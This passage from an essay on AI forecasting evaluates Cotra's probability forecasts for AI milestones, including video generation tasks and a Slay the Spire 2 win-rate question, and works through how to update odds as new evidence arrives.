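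Pairing easy and hard tasks can also hide a forecaster's bias. If AI progresses faster than expected, the 80% forecasts look better and the 20% forecasts look worse, so the overall score may hardly change. It therefore helps to also compare the number of tasks AI has done with the number forecast. Cotra's probabilities add up to an expected total of five tasks. By August AI had clearly done two, and the four disputed ones could bring the total to six, so the count doesn't yet show whether Cotra was too cautious. Cotra estimates that AI reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast.

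The two video tasks are even more closely connected, because an AI that can make the long film can almost certainly make the short one. Giving the short film 80% and the long film 20% therefore implies that an AI able to make the short film has only a 25% chance of being able to make the long one. In August, Cotra thought most of the difficulty might lie in making four coherent minutes, and that the two thresholds were too close together. If an AI able to make the short film had a 50% chance of being able to make the long one, the forecast for the long film should have been 40%.

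Cotra also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and acknowledged that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A good score on them would therefore be weak evidence of how well Cotra can forecast AI performance on vaguer tasks.

### A forecast that is still open

Slay the Spire 2 is a good task to carry forward because the result is measurable. Cotra's wording first needs to be more precise, since the standard changed from a top player in January to a top player with 50 hours of practice in August. Experienced top players win about 95% of runs at the highest difficulty, but someone with only 50 hours of practice might win far fewer. If that player won half, GPT-6 Astra's 35% would already be fairly close.

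A clearer version of the question is whether, by 31 December 2027, a general model will win at least 90 of 100 runs at the highest difficulty after no more than 50 hours of practice. The model would use a generic scaffold and have no special training on the game. The game has been out since March 2026, so newer models may have been trained on guides to it. If so, the testers should use a similarly complicated game that came out later, as Cotra specified.

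Going from 35% to 90% means raising the odds from 0.54 to 9, or about 17-fold. At the pace of the Remote Labor Index, where the odds rose 27-fold in 13 months, this would take about 11 months, from October to September 2027. Models improved much faster on the original game, going from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months. At that pace, a model could reach 90% early in 2027.

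Both dates are before the deadline, but the models tested in October may have benefited from guides, and the limit on practice could matter a lot. A forecaster on 5 December 2026 might therefore give, for example, a 60% chance. For Cotra's original deadline, less than four weeks later, 2% would be more reasonable.

The forecaster should also decide in advance which observations would change the 60% forecast. A useful one would be a new model winning at least 65% of runs at the highest difficulty by the end of March 2027. Suppose this has a 60% chance if AI is going to meet the deadline, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would triple the odds, from 1.5 to 4.5, and raise the forecast to 82%. Not seeing it would halve the odds and lower the forecast to 43%.

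Evidence about learning from practice would matter even more. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2, got much better at a board game by playing it ten times, which no earlier model had done. Testers could let one of these models play Slay the Spire 2 for 50 hours while keeping notes, then compare its final win rate with that of a fresh copy without the notes. The forecast should fall well below 60% if the notes made no difference. It should rise if the notes helped a lot and helped just as much in a game too new for the model to have read about.
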